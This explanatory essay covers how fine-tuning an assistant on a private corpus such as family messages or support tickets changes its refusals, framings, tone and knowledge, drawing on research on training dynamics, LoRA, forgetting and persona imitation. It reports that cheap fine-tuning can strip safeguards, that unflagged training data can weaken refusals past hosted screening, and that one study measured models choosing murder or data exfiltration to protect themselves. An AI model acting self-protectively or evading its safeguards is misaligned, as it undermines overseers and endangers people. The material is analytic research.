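# Fine-tuning a deployed AI model on a private corpus: what it overrides and what it leaves in place

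## What a deployed model inherits and why its users retrain it

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, more specific body of text. It lets people who could never afford to build a model adapt one to their own purposes. A company can train a model on its support records, for example, or a family on its messages. They usually start with an assistant that its developer has already trained to decline certain requests, to handle certain subjects with caution or from a particular angle, and to answer in a helpful, even voice. That assistant is the starting model. Its refusals, framings, tone and assistant role are its inherited alignment, and the text that the new owner trains it on is the private corpus.

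A private corpus seldom has anything to do with the alignment a model inherits from its developer. A family chat, for example, rarely discusses when a chatbot should decline a question. But training on the chat changes the same model that produces the refusals, and it may remove some of the developer's alignment, weaken some of it and leave some untouched.

### How developers build an assistant

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn text into a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train the model by adjusting its weights in stages.

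Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The developer runs an enormous collection of text through the model and adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the result is an approximation of how language continues in a given context, not a table of stored replies. Pretraining gives the model grammar, most of its factual knowledge, much of its skill and a huge range of voices, from legal briefs to forum quarrels, but no fixed role. A pretrained model given a question may answer it or continue with more questions, as an exam paper would.

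Some developers then add midtraining, in which the model keeps predicting tokens but on a chosen set of documents. They may do this to improve its coding or mathematics, or to instil values through documents that describe how an assistant should behave and why.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns the model into an assistant. The developer collects requests paired with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses token by token. The model learns from these pairs to answer the user rather than merely continue the text, and it picks up its usual formats and the stock wording of its refusals. The owner of a private corpus later applies the same technique with different examples.

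In the next stage, preference training, people or a model standing in for them compare answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better-rated kind more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known version, uses the comparisons to produce a reward signal, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs themselves. Much of the model's fine judgement comes from this stage, including when to decline a request, how much to hedge, how warm to sound, and which side of a dispute to mention first.

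The stages overlap more than this sequence suggests, and they all shape the same set of weights. A refusal may draw on pretraining text in which people decline requests, a few thousand example refusals from SFT, and raters' low scores for answers that went too far.

### Weights and outside filters

Lin counts the idea of a neutral model under a removable safety layer among the six misconceptions, because SFT and RLHF change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Even without this later training, the model would not be neutral, because it would still have the norms, omissions and sampling biases of its pretraining data.

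Providers can also run filters outside the model's weights. One classifier can stop certain prompts before they reach the model, and another can block or overwrite certain replies. The official app for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 filters politically sensitive topics this way, in addition to the censorship that DeepSeek trained into the weights. Fine-tuning does not change these filters. They are not included when someone downloads the weights, so the downloaded model runs without them even before any further training.

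A person who runs a fine-tuned copy of a model at home and finds it franker than the company's app may be seeing only the effect of the app's filter or its system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. A fair comparison keeps filters, system prompt and sampling settings the same and changes only the weights.

### Four things that training might override

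People who say that fine-tuning "overrides" a model's alignment can mean quite different things.

They may mean refusals, where the starting model declined a request and the fine-tuned one answers it. Some of these may be over-refusals, where the model declined a harmless request because it looked like a harmful one, and most owners would be glad to lose those.

They may mean framings, where the model answers in both cases but its stance, emphasis, hedging or omissions differ. Refusals and framings can change independently. For example, a model might stop declining questions about a political event but still give its developer's preferred account of it.

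Tone and the assistant role are the most visible things a deployed model inherits. They include its tidy lists, disclaimers and offers of further help, and the underlying convention that the speaker is an assistant. Users notice a change in these within a sentence or two and can easily mistake it for a deeper change, but a model that now swears may still refuse everything it refused before.

The last sense concerns factual knowledge. An owner may want the model to give this year's returns policy instead of a generic one, or to know which cousin moved to Leeds. Success in teaching the model such facts shows little about whether its refusals have changed, and vice versa.

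### A family and a firm

Suppose a family exports fifteen years of messages and trains a model on them. The family wants the model to write like its members, know the nicknames and old jokes, and talk about a grandfather's drinking or a disputed election without three sentences of caution first. It presumably does not want the model to help a fourteen-year-old buy drugs. But the messages contain almost no formal refusals, and few requests that would call for one.

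A firm that sells cleaning chemicals might train a model on its policies, product manuals and closed support tickets. It would want the model to give correct procedures in the house style, to refuse less often when customers ask which two products are dangerous to mix, and to refuse some new requests, such as those for legal advice. The model can keep its assistant role, which suits the firm well enough.

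| | The family wants | The firm wants |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Frank talk on private subjects; dangerous requests still declined | Routine product questions answered; new limits set by company policy |
| Framings | The family's own outlook in place of hedging | The company's line on its products, and no politics |
| Tone and role | The voices of particular people | The same assistant in house style |
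| Facts | Names, events, shared history | Current policies and procedures |

The firm's goals are common. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) lists brand voice and adherence to organisational policy among the main reasons to fine-tune. Airbnb, a real counterpart to the firm, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. IANS does not specify how Airbnb customised them.

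The only evidence for the family case is an anecdote. A blogger writing as morlockelloi describes fine-tuning a frontier model on several years of messenger conversation between two people and reports that, in comparison tests, it was "far less 'aligned'" than the original. The post includes no protocol or numbers, so its explanation, that spontaneous talk somehow overrides the developer's training, is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

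### Why not just use a prompt?

Both owners have cheaper options that leave the model's weights unchanged. They can write a system prompt or use retrieval, in which a search step finds passages relevant to each question and adds them to the prompt. With retrieval, a firm that changes its returns policy can replace the document the same day, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps the old policy in its weights until someone retrains it. Retrieval also lets a family delete a message and know that it is gone.

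Google Cloud advises customers to start with prompting and to tune only if errors persist. Tuning can make a model's behaviour consistent without a page of instructions in every prompt. A system prompt can also change behaviour considerably while it is in use, though it leaves the weights unchanged, so Microsoft overstates the difference when it says that prompting and retrieval "do not change model behavior". In its worked example of summarising medical research, Microsoft reports that fine-tuning raised task accuracy from 70–80% to 88–95% and shortened prompts from 800–1,200 tokens to 200–400. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning, does not explain how it scored accuracy.

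### Who can fine-tune what in late 2026

Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for download, and nobody inspects the corpus or the result. Fine-tuning a small model takes only modest equipment, especially with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

Many American firms have taken this route, often with Chinese models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported on a congressional investigation which found that start-ups and Fortune 500 companies were adopting such models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good at the work. Its examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the owner of the coding tool Cursor. According to IANS, DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent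 at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. DoorDash and Airbnb told investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widespread the practice is.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns in its foreword that a downloaded model can pass into other products under new names, "each carrying the original model's training and behavior". It also warns that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from one Chinese model. Both warnings can be true only if some inherited behaviour is much easier to remove than the rest.

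The other route is a hosted service, where the customer uploads examples and the provider trains the model and keeps the weights. For one class of hosted models, Microsoft says the tuned version is for the customer's use alone, but the customer cannot download it. The choice of top models has narrowed, and OpenAI is ending its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and to inactive ones on 2 July, and will stop new training jobs for everybody else on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires their base models. For fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, it set that date at 23 October 2026.

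Other providers still offer fine-tuning. In the spring of 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), along with open models such as Qwen-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. It listed GPT-5 only for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a scoring rule instead of example answers. By May, Microsoft had moved GPT-5 fine-tuning from private preview to general availability, with gated access. Google offers supervised, preference and reinforcement tuning for its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite for the reinforcement method. Google also tunes open models for its customers, including its own Gemma 4, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

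Amazon lets customers use more models than it lets them fine-tune. AWS's *Models at a glance* includes Anthropic's Claude 5.x models, but the only Anthropic model in *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. As elsewhere, the fine-tuning options are better for open models. Another Amazon service, SageMaker AI, added reinforcement fine-tuning for twelve more of them in March 2026, including several Qwen3 models and smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, according to *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026).

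Most experiments on fine-tuning use small open models and public datasets in place of private corpora. The choice of models is a fairly minor weakness, because in the current market they are close to what a family or a mid-sized firm can train. The public datasets are a larger concern, because a set of tidy instructions and answers looks very little like fifteen years of family messages.

Hosted services also run safety checks on fine-tuning. According to its 2025 documentation, Microsoft first screens the training data and fails the job if harmful content exceeds a severity threshold, then tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. A real family's messages, which include joking threats and accounts of bad weeks, might well fail the data screening. OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions, illicit advice and propaganda. Too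 many failures in any category block deployment, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide.

Data screening can miss training data that weakens a model's refusals. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarised experiments in which data that moderation tools did not flag still had this effect. Tests of the finished model can detect weakened refusals, but they are not designed to detect other changes its owner may not want, such as the model becoming preachier or more timid, or adopting an opinion that breaks no rule. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations as well.

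### How experiments measure the change

A refusal rate is the share of test requests that a model declines. You can't interpret it without knowing which requests were used. When the requests are harmless but resemble harmful ones ("how do I kill a Python process?"), it is called the over-refusal rate, and lower is better.

The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. Many papers call it the attack success rate, even when the test involves no attack. If a starting model answers 4 of 200 harmful requests and its fine-tuned version answers 24, the rate has risen from 2% to 12%. A writer could accurately call this a sixfold increase or say that the model still withholds an answer in 88% of cases.

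The refusal rate and the harmful-compliance rate on a set of harmful requests may not add up to 100%, because a model may also ramble, answer a different question or give advice too vague to use. Graders treat such replies differently. A simple grader searches for stock phrases of apology and counts every reply without one as compliance. A stricter grader, usually another language model with written criteria, counts only replies that would help with the request. The simple grader is less reliable after fine-tuning on a private corpus, because the model may have learned to refuse in the family's own words ("lol no"), which the grader counts as compliance.

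Harmful compliance and over-refusal should be measured together, because a model that answers everything gets a perfect score on over-refusal and the worst possible score on harmful compliance. A drop in refusals alone therefore doesn't show whether the chemicals firm got what it wanted.

To measure a change in framing, researchers give each answer a stance score, a number for the position it takes. The scale might run from −1 (firmly against) through 0 (balanced) to +1 (firmly for). They average the scores over many questions and repeated answers, then subtract the starting model's average from the fine-tuned model's. Refusals and omissions are recurring problems. A refusal has no stance, so if the fine-tuned model answers questions that the starting model refused, the two averages cover different questions, and an apparent shift may come entirely from the new ones. Omissions are harder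 to handle because an answer about a massacre that leaves out the deaths can read as balanced, and a rater who sees only the answer would score it 0.

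## How supervised fine-tuning changes a model's output

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a series of small adjustments to the model's weights. These adjustments cause any resulting change in the model's refusals, tone or knowledge, including changes the owner never intended.

### One training step

Suppose a cousin in the family chat asks who is coming to the beach on Sunday, and an aunt replies "lol see you there". The cousin's message is the context and the aunt's reply is the target. The model predicts the reply one token at a time. Before each prediction it receives the aunt's actual words up to that point, even if it would have written something else.

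The loss adds up how improbable the reply was:

L = −Σ log p(token | context)

The loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. An assistant rarely opens with "lol", so suppose the model assigns that token a probability of 0.02. The loss on it is then −log 0.02 = 3.91 nats. After "lol see you", the word "there" is easy to predict. If the model assigns it a probability of 0.90, the loss is only 0.11 nats.

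The model computes its probabilities from logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit shows how the loss would change if that logit rose. It equals the token's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the token the aunt wrote and 0 for every other token. For "lol" the gradient is 0.02 − 1 = −0.98, and for "there" it is 0.90 − 1 = −0.10. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so it raises both, but it pushes almost ten times as hard on "lol".

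The table shows a worked example for the opener, with a vocabulary of four tokens and an exaggerated step that moves each logit by half its gradient.

| Opening token | Probability before | Gradient on its logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.54 |
| That | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.27 |
| I | 0.13 | +0.13 | 0.15 |
| lol | 0.02 | −0.98 | 0.04 |

One training step doubles the probability of "lol", but the same step would raise the probability of "there" only from 0.90 to 0.91. "That" and "I" become more probable even though their logits fall, because the logit of "Sure" falls further.

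The training program can't set logits directly, because the model computes them afresh from its weights for every context. Instead it works backwards through the network to find how each weight affected the loss, then changes every weight a little:

new weight = old weight − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. In practice the program averages the gradients over a batch of examples before each update.

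### Where the corpus pulls hardest

Training therefore changes the model most where the corpus differs from its predictions. In a family's messages, slang, nicknames, abrupt openings and the absence of disclaimers contribute much more to the gradient than grammar and common words, most of which the model already predicts. The gradient also shrinks as the model learns. Once the model gives "lol" a probability of 0.90, the gradient on that token's logit has shrunk to −0.10.

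A token can be improbable for two reasons, however. The model may spread most of its probability over many other tokens, or it may put nearly all of it on one other token. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.02 in both cases, so the loss is the same. If the remaining 0.98 is spread evenly over 98 tokens, the gradient with respect to the logits has a length of 0.98. If it is all on one token, the length rises to 1.39.

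*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the second case a "confident conflict" and argues that it causes most of the damage to a model's other abilities. The researchers trained the small assistant model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 19,000 maths problems with answers written by a much larger Qwen model. Its maths average rose from 68.3 to 69.4, while its average on three general benchmarks fell from 81.1 to 76.5. The decline on the general benchmarks almost disappeared when they excluded from the loss the tokens that ranked in the bottom 15% for both probability and uncertainty.

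The result is convincing evidence of what caused the damage, but less convincing evidence of its size. Most of the fall came from one benchmark, a Chinese test of pronoun resolution, where the score dropped from 85.2 to 74.5. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the model lost only 0.6 points. The overall scores of two larger models also fell, by 3.2 and 6.0 points.

The aunt's "lol" is probably a confident conflict, since a deployed assistant is nearly certain to begin differently. If so, the family has a difficult choice, because the tokens that most damage the model's other abilities also carry the voice the family wants. *InfoSFT* (2026) describes the same trade-off between learning improbable tokens and preserving earlier abilities. It proposes giving the most weight to tokens of medium probability, which would suit the firm's product manuals better than the aunt's writing.

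### Why behaviour outside the corpus changes

The loss is computed only from the probabilities the model assigns to the target tokens in the corpus. If a change to the weights makes "lol" more probable and also makes the model less likely to decline a dangerous request, only the first effect shows up in the loss. During the developer's training, such a change would have raised the loss on example refusals, but the family's messages contain almost none.

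In a toy example of how this drift adds up, a single weight affects both the casual opener in a chat and the opening of a refusal elsewhere. Each training step raises the weight enough to lower the refusal's logit by 0.1 relative to its alternatives. If the refusal starts at a probability of 0.90, one step lowers it to 0.89, which nobody would notice, but twenty steps lower it to 0.55. If the weight affected the refusal in the opposite direction, the same training would make the refusal more likely.

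*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how training examples influence one another, gives the general form. After one step on a training example with context x_u and reply y_u, the log-probabilities for some other context x_o change by approximately

−η · A(x_o) · K(x_o, x_u) · G(x_u, y_u)

G is the prediction minus the target on the training example, and it drives the update. K measures how much the logits for the two contexts depend on the same weights in the same way. A converts the resulting change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. The training example has almost no effect on the other context when K is close to zero, but it can have a strong effect when K is large, even if a human reader would see nothing in common between the two texts. For example, after a training step on a 4, a network learning to read handwritten digits becomes slightly more likely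 to label a 9 as a 4.

The formula is a good approximation only for small steps, and the thesis tested its predictions on language models of at most 3 billion parameters. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) uses the formula to propose an explanation for one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with phrases from the answer to another. A family's model that mentions the beach house in a reply about mortgages may be doing the same.

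Earlier research found that the first token of a reply largely determines whether a refusal follows, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) considers only that token when it applies the formula to over-refusal. Fine-tuning on a corpus of casual replies changes the model's output most at this same token, so it can affect refusals even if the corpus contains no requests the model should refuse.

Research on the internals of fine-tuned models also suggests that old and new behaviour use some of the same features, which are recurring patterns in a model's internal activity. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that SFT for reasoning repurposes some existing features and suppresses others. A repurposed feature may no longer serve its old purpose as well.

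The amount of forgetting varies a great deal. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that it depends on how far the model's output probabilities move on the new task, which they measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers tends to find a solution close to the starting point, whereas SFT can end up arbitrarily far away. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* reports that using a smaller learning rate for SFT can substantially reduce the loss of general performance with comparable gains on the target task, though it does not always eliminate the loss.

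### What a LoRA adapter restricts

A language model stores most of its weights in large matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each chosen matrix W frozen and makes the model compute with

W + BA

where B and A are two thin matrices that start with a product of zero and that training then fills in. If W measures 4096 by 4096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B measures 4096 by 8 and A measures 8 by 4096, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

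The rank limits the variety of changes to each matrix. A picks out eight directions in the matrix's input, and B turns them into a correction along eight directions in the matrix's output. The adapter therefore can't make an unrelated correction for every kind of input. The rank doesn't limit how large the correction is or how many behaviours depend on those eight directions. An adapter usually covers many matrices in many layers. A change in an early layer also alters the input to every later one.

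LoRA leaves the original weights W unchanged, so detaching the adapter restores the starting model exactly. While the adapter is attached, however, the model computes with the sum of W and the adapter's update, and no second copy of the original model runs alongside it to supply the original refusals. The family also can't remove the changes that weakened a refusal while keeping those that reproduce the aunt's voice, because the same small matrices hold both.

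### How much of a response comes from fine-tuning

Researchers who have a model from both before and after fine-tuning can estimate how much the fine-tuning contributes to a particular response. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) introduced a measure of this, called the Tuning Contribution, in *TuCo*. They compared pretrained models with the assistants that developers had made from them, so the fine-tuning they measured is the kind that produces inherited alignment.

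The method relies on the structure of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers called the hidden state. At every layer, Nuti and his colleagues feed the fine-tuned model's current hidden state to both the fine-tuned layer and the matching pretrained layer. The pretrained layer's output is the pretraining component (PTC). The fine-tuned layer's output minus the pretrained layer's is the fine-tuning component (FTC). The two always add up to what the fine-tuned layer actually produced. The final score uses the totals over all layers at the last token of the prompt:

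TuCo = ‖ΣFTC‖ / (‖ΣPTC‖ + ‖ΣFTC‖)

The double bars stand for the size of each total, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If the fine-tuning total has size 10 and the pretraining total has size 90, TuCo is 0.10.

How much the developer's fine-tuning contributes to a model's output depends heavily on the input, even before an owner changes anything. In eight of the nine models, a randomly chosen assistant chat had a higher TuCo than a random passage of web text at least 89% of the time. For the ninth, a version of Zephyr, the figure was 63%. TuCo also tended to be lower for prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, especially when they succeeded. It may well be lower for prompts laid out like message logs too, though the experiments did not include any.

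The fine-tuning component affects a model's stated opinions and abilities as well as its manner. Nuti and colleagues also multiplied this component by factors from 0.75 to 1.25 while the models ran. When they increased it by 25% in Llama 2 13B, the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%. They take this as a sign that such beliefs feature strongly in the fine-tuning data, though they did not examine the data. Choosing the best factor for each subject raised average MMLU scores by 1 to 3 points.

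After the first layer, the pretrained layers work on hidden states that fine-tuned layers have already altered. The pretraining component is therefore an output that neither the original model nor the fine-tuned model would produce alone, though it is easy to mistake for the original model's answer. Contributions from different layers can also cancel in the total, so a low score doesn't prove that fine-tuning did little. An owner could in principle use the same formula to compare a starting model with its privately fine-tuned version, but would need to test whether the score is meaningful there.

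### What happens to knowledge

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how fine-tuning changes a model's weights. They trained five pretrained Llama models on short factual questions about places, then tested them on other questions without reference documents. Before training, they sorted the facts by how often each model could already complete them correctly.

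Accuracy peaked at 240 training examples, and models trained on 1,920 did up to 14% worse. Training on unfamiliar facts lowered accuracy the most. With 1,920 examples, Llama 3 8B scored 45.5% after training on facts that it had never completed correctly, compared with 57.5% after training on facts that it had completed correctly between a quarter and half of the time. Even on the questions that the pretrained model answered most reliably, it scored 83.5% after training on unfamiliar facts, about ten points lower than after training on well-known ones.

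Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in the output probabilities when they compared the first token of each answer before and after training. The gap between the two models narrowed as the number of training examples rose to 240, then widened again, most of all for unfamiliar facts. Accuracy fell as the gap grew, consistent with the link Shenfeld and colleagues found between forgetting and the distance between models.

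They then examined which parameters had changed. In Llama 3 8B, more than 70% of the total change was in fewer than 1% of the parameters. They reset the most-changed parameters to their pretrained values, a few per cent at a time, and tested the model after each reset.

| Most-changed parameters reset | Share of total change removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.0% |
| 1% | 71% | 46.7% |
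| 20% | 92% | 54.8% |
| 40% | 96% | 55.4% |
| 60% | 99% | 1.5% |

These figures are for the model trained on 1,920 unfamiliar facts, which benefited most from the reset. Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the updates add nothing to the model's knowledge. The last row complicates that conclusion, because extending the reset from 40% to 60% of the parameters removed less than 3% of the total change but destroyed the model's ability to answer. These small, scattered changes had probably taught the pretrained model to answer questions at all. In a model trained on 240 examples of well-known facts, resetting only 20% of the parameters cut accuracy from 54.0% to 46.5%.

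The size of a change in the weights is therefore a poor guide to its importance. An owner who compares the weights before and after training can see where they changed most but can't tell from this which behaviours the training affected. The experiment also began with pretrained models, which had no refusals or assistant role to lose.

### Training on text that another model wrote

Training can also damage abilities unrelated to the corpus, and it matters who wrote the training text. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, Prasanna, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained several models on answers to everyday chat requests written by other models, which they call off-model text. The trained models mostly kept their scores on MMLU and an instruction-following test, but some did much worse on maths that required long reasoning. Removing the simple maths problems from the training data made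 no difference.

Imitation of a weaker writer explains only part of the loss, because training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also harmed weaker Qwen models. Prasanna and colleagues tentatively favour another explanation, that the trained model adopts an unfamiliar style of reasoning and uses it badly. A small amount of further training on the model's own earlier answers to general questions usually restored its scores, so the model had mostly kept the ability but had more trouble using it. An odd voice alone is not enough to cause the damage, since models trained on their own answers written in the voice of a pirate lost little except on the instruction-following test.

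de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found a large loss in a more realistic setting. They trained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 examples by Claude Opus that applied a philosophy of impermanence to many kinds of question. The aim was to make the model less inclined to protect its own interests. They measured this by how often it chose murder or the exfiltration of data in fictional scenarios, and the average of the two rates fell from over 40% to about 2%. But accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 70% to 48%.

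That result came from LoRA. In a single run that trained all the weights instead, accuracy was 50.5%. The adapter did not protect an ability that the training data didn't cover. GPQA doesn't measure refusals, which need their own comparison of the two methods. Part of the loss came from unfinished answers. In the run that trained all the weights, only about 71% of responses reached a final answer, compared with 98% for the starting model. Even on the questions it completed, the trained model did worse than the starting model.

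Replay prevented most of the damage. De la Fuente and Conmy had the original Qwen model answer 2,956 general requests and mixed its answers into the training data from the start, where they made up about 23% of the examples. Over three runs, accuracy averaged 68.7%, and the rate of murder and exfiltration stayed at 4%. When Claude Sonnet answered the same requests instead, accuracy was only 38.9%, against 71.7% with Qwen's answers in the matching run. In an earlier series of runs, adding replay only after the main training restored accuracy but largely erased the new behaviour.

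The two groups disagree somewhat about how well improbability predicts the harm. Prasanna and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the loss of ability and perplexity, a measure of a text's average improbability for the model. Lists of random-looking numbers had a higher perplexity than chat answers but did much less harm. In de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments with a smaller model, the writers whose text was least probable for that model did the most damage. They also found that leaving out the 5% of tokens that were most improbable for Qwen3-32B raised its LoRA result from 48% to 63%. Both groups' findings could be true if the harm depends on a few tokens that redirect the model's reasoning, since so few tokens would have little effect on perplexity, which is averaged over the whole text. The confident conflicts in Diao and colleagues would fit this explanation, but none of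 these experiments tests it directly.

### What this suggests for text written by people

Neither group trained on human-written text, so any conclusion about private corpora is an inference. All human writing is off-model, and family messages resemble an assistant's prose less than another assistant's answers do. On that reasoning, a model fine-tuned on family messages would get worse at long, multi-step problems, even if it still chats fluently and recalls simple facts such as capital cities.

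Training on family messages may also do less damage because they contain hardly any worked reasoning for the model to imitate. In one experiment, Prasanna and colleagues took two Qwen models that can reason before answering and trained them on answers alone, with reasoning switched off. The models lost less ability when reasoning was switched on again. The firm may face more risk than the family. Its support tickets do contain some reasoning, but they often jump from the complaint to the fix, and a model might learn to skip the diagnosis. Both owners could check by giving their model the same multi-step problems before and after training.

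Replay should help with human-written corpora, as it did with Claude's answers, because it keeps part of the training on text in the model's own style. It might also dilute the family's voice, because every replayed answer is in the assistant's voice. An experiment by Prasanna and colleagues suggests that labels could reduce this conflict. They trained models on an equal mix of their own answers and another model's, with a different label in the system prompt for each. The loss of ability appeared only under the other model's label. The separation was clear with LoRA, but one Llama model failed to keep the two apart when the researchers trained all its weights. A family that labelled its messages in the same way might get the aunt's voice in the family chat and the starting model's own habits for a question about tax.

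## What a private corpus teaches and how far it carries

The aunt's voice is the easier part of what the family wants. Experiments with real message archives suggest that fine-tuning can copy a person's writing style well enough to fool many of their friends, but is much less dependable at reproducing what the person thinks or remembers. Similarly, a company's model can pick up a tone from a hundred examples and still get the returns policy wrong after training on thousands.

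### Imitating a person from their messages

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, built imitations of 12 people from their messages and tested them on 114 judges who knew those people. Each judge chatted by text for three minutes with either the real person or a model, then decided which one it was. Some topics, such as a favourite holiday, required personal knowledge, while others, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, required almost none. The researchers matched the models' typing speed to the person's so that quick replies would not reveal the model.

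The fine-tuned models were copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open assistant, each trained with LoRA to write one person's actual replies. The commercial models were not fine-tuned. Their prompts included 15 to 38 sample messages for style, and a memory system supplied facts from a structured summary of the person's message history. Most of the fine-tuned models used the memory system too.

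| Who was replying | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5% |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25% |
| Llama 8B, 500 training examples, with memory | 25% |
| Llama 8B, 4,000 training examples, with memory | 35% |
| Llama 8B, full message history, no memory | 42% |
| Llama 8B, full message history, with memory | 44% |
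| The real person | 71% |

The best imitation's 44% pass rate is closer to success than it looks, because judges took the real person for a machine in 29% of chats. Most of the improvement came from training on more messages. The memory system added only two points to the pass rate, well within the margin of error. With it, the average rating of how human the model seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose from 3.50 to 4.17 on personal topics but fell from 3.48 to 3.19 on impersonal ones. The models also sometimes brought up remembered details where they didn't belong.

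The prompted models usually failed because they still sounded like assistants, polished and far too enthusiastic. Fine-tuning removed much of that manner, but it also made the models change the subject abruptly or reverse an opinion halfway through a chat. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues think the training messages are the likely cause, since people often write in response to events outside the chat. The aunt's "see you there" makes sense because the family is going to the beach. A model trained only on the text may learn that people announce plans for no apparent reason. Judges who asked about something current, such as a recent game or the local weather, consistently caught the models. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work, because the models stayed in character.

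The comparison probably favours fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned models learned style from far more messages than the prompted ones were given. With 500 examples, the fine-tuned model only matched Claude. Most of the judges were computer science students in their early twenties, and those who seldom texted the person did poorly even when they were close friends or siblings.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, separated a person's voice from their opinions. One volunteer gave them 72,652 private messages spanning ten years, which they used to make Qwen2.5-7B imitate the volunteer. Some versions used LoRA, some used retrieval or a similar memory system, and some combined the two. Seven people who had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years then ranked the candidate replies to each question, with the volunteer's real reply hidden among them. Five strangers,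 who had only a short profile of the volunteer, did the same.

The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any other. The strangers did not, and they significantly preferred the replies of an untrained model with a memory system to the volunteer's own. Outsiders can judge only whether a model sounds like a person, so a family that wants to know whether its model sounds like the aunt would do better to ask her relatives.

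Among the friends, fine-tuning alone beat retrieval alone in 61% of direct comparisons. Combining the two beat fine-tuning alone in 61% and retrieval alone in 69%. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where brevity and phrasing matter, and retrieval helped most with opinions and preferences. When asked to choose between big cities and smaller ones, the volunteer picked big cities for the people one meets there. The fine-tuned model called it a tough one and said "Both have their own appeal!" This is only one example, but it shows the kind of assistant-like hedging the family hoped to lose, and the friend's casual tone makes it harder to notice.

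In the combined system, the overlap with the volunteer's own wording rose as the researchers added older messages, levelled off after about eight years and then fell slightly. If a family has fifteen years of messages, the oldest may add little, or may make the model write like a teenager when the person is now thirty.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate a person without fine-tuning. They prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro with the lead author's personality scores, a description of his writing style, a 2,400-word autobiography and 50 passages retrieved from his archive of 434,085 messages. In their Personal Imitation Game, a judge chats with two players at once and has to pick the real person. Judges picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds against a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and in 7 of 20 against the author himself. Neither rate differs reliably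 from chance with so few rounds, and the author was handling two chats at once in the rounds he played.

When judges spotted the system, they often said it overdid the style. It used too many emojis and opened three messages with the same greeting. It was also too agreeable. When one judge called it incompetent, it did not react, and the judge said the author "would've pushed back". The prompt told the model to stay on topic, which may have discouraged arguments.

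Fine-tuning should do better than prompting on the first of these faults. A prompt that lists a greeting as typical can lead the model to use it every time, whereas a model trained on the messages also learns how rarely the greeting appears. None of these experiments tested this directly. Their prompted systems also all used models from 2024, so the gap between prompting and fine-tuning in *IMPersona* may be smaller with the models of late 2026.

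### Teaching a company's tone

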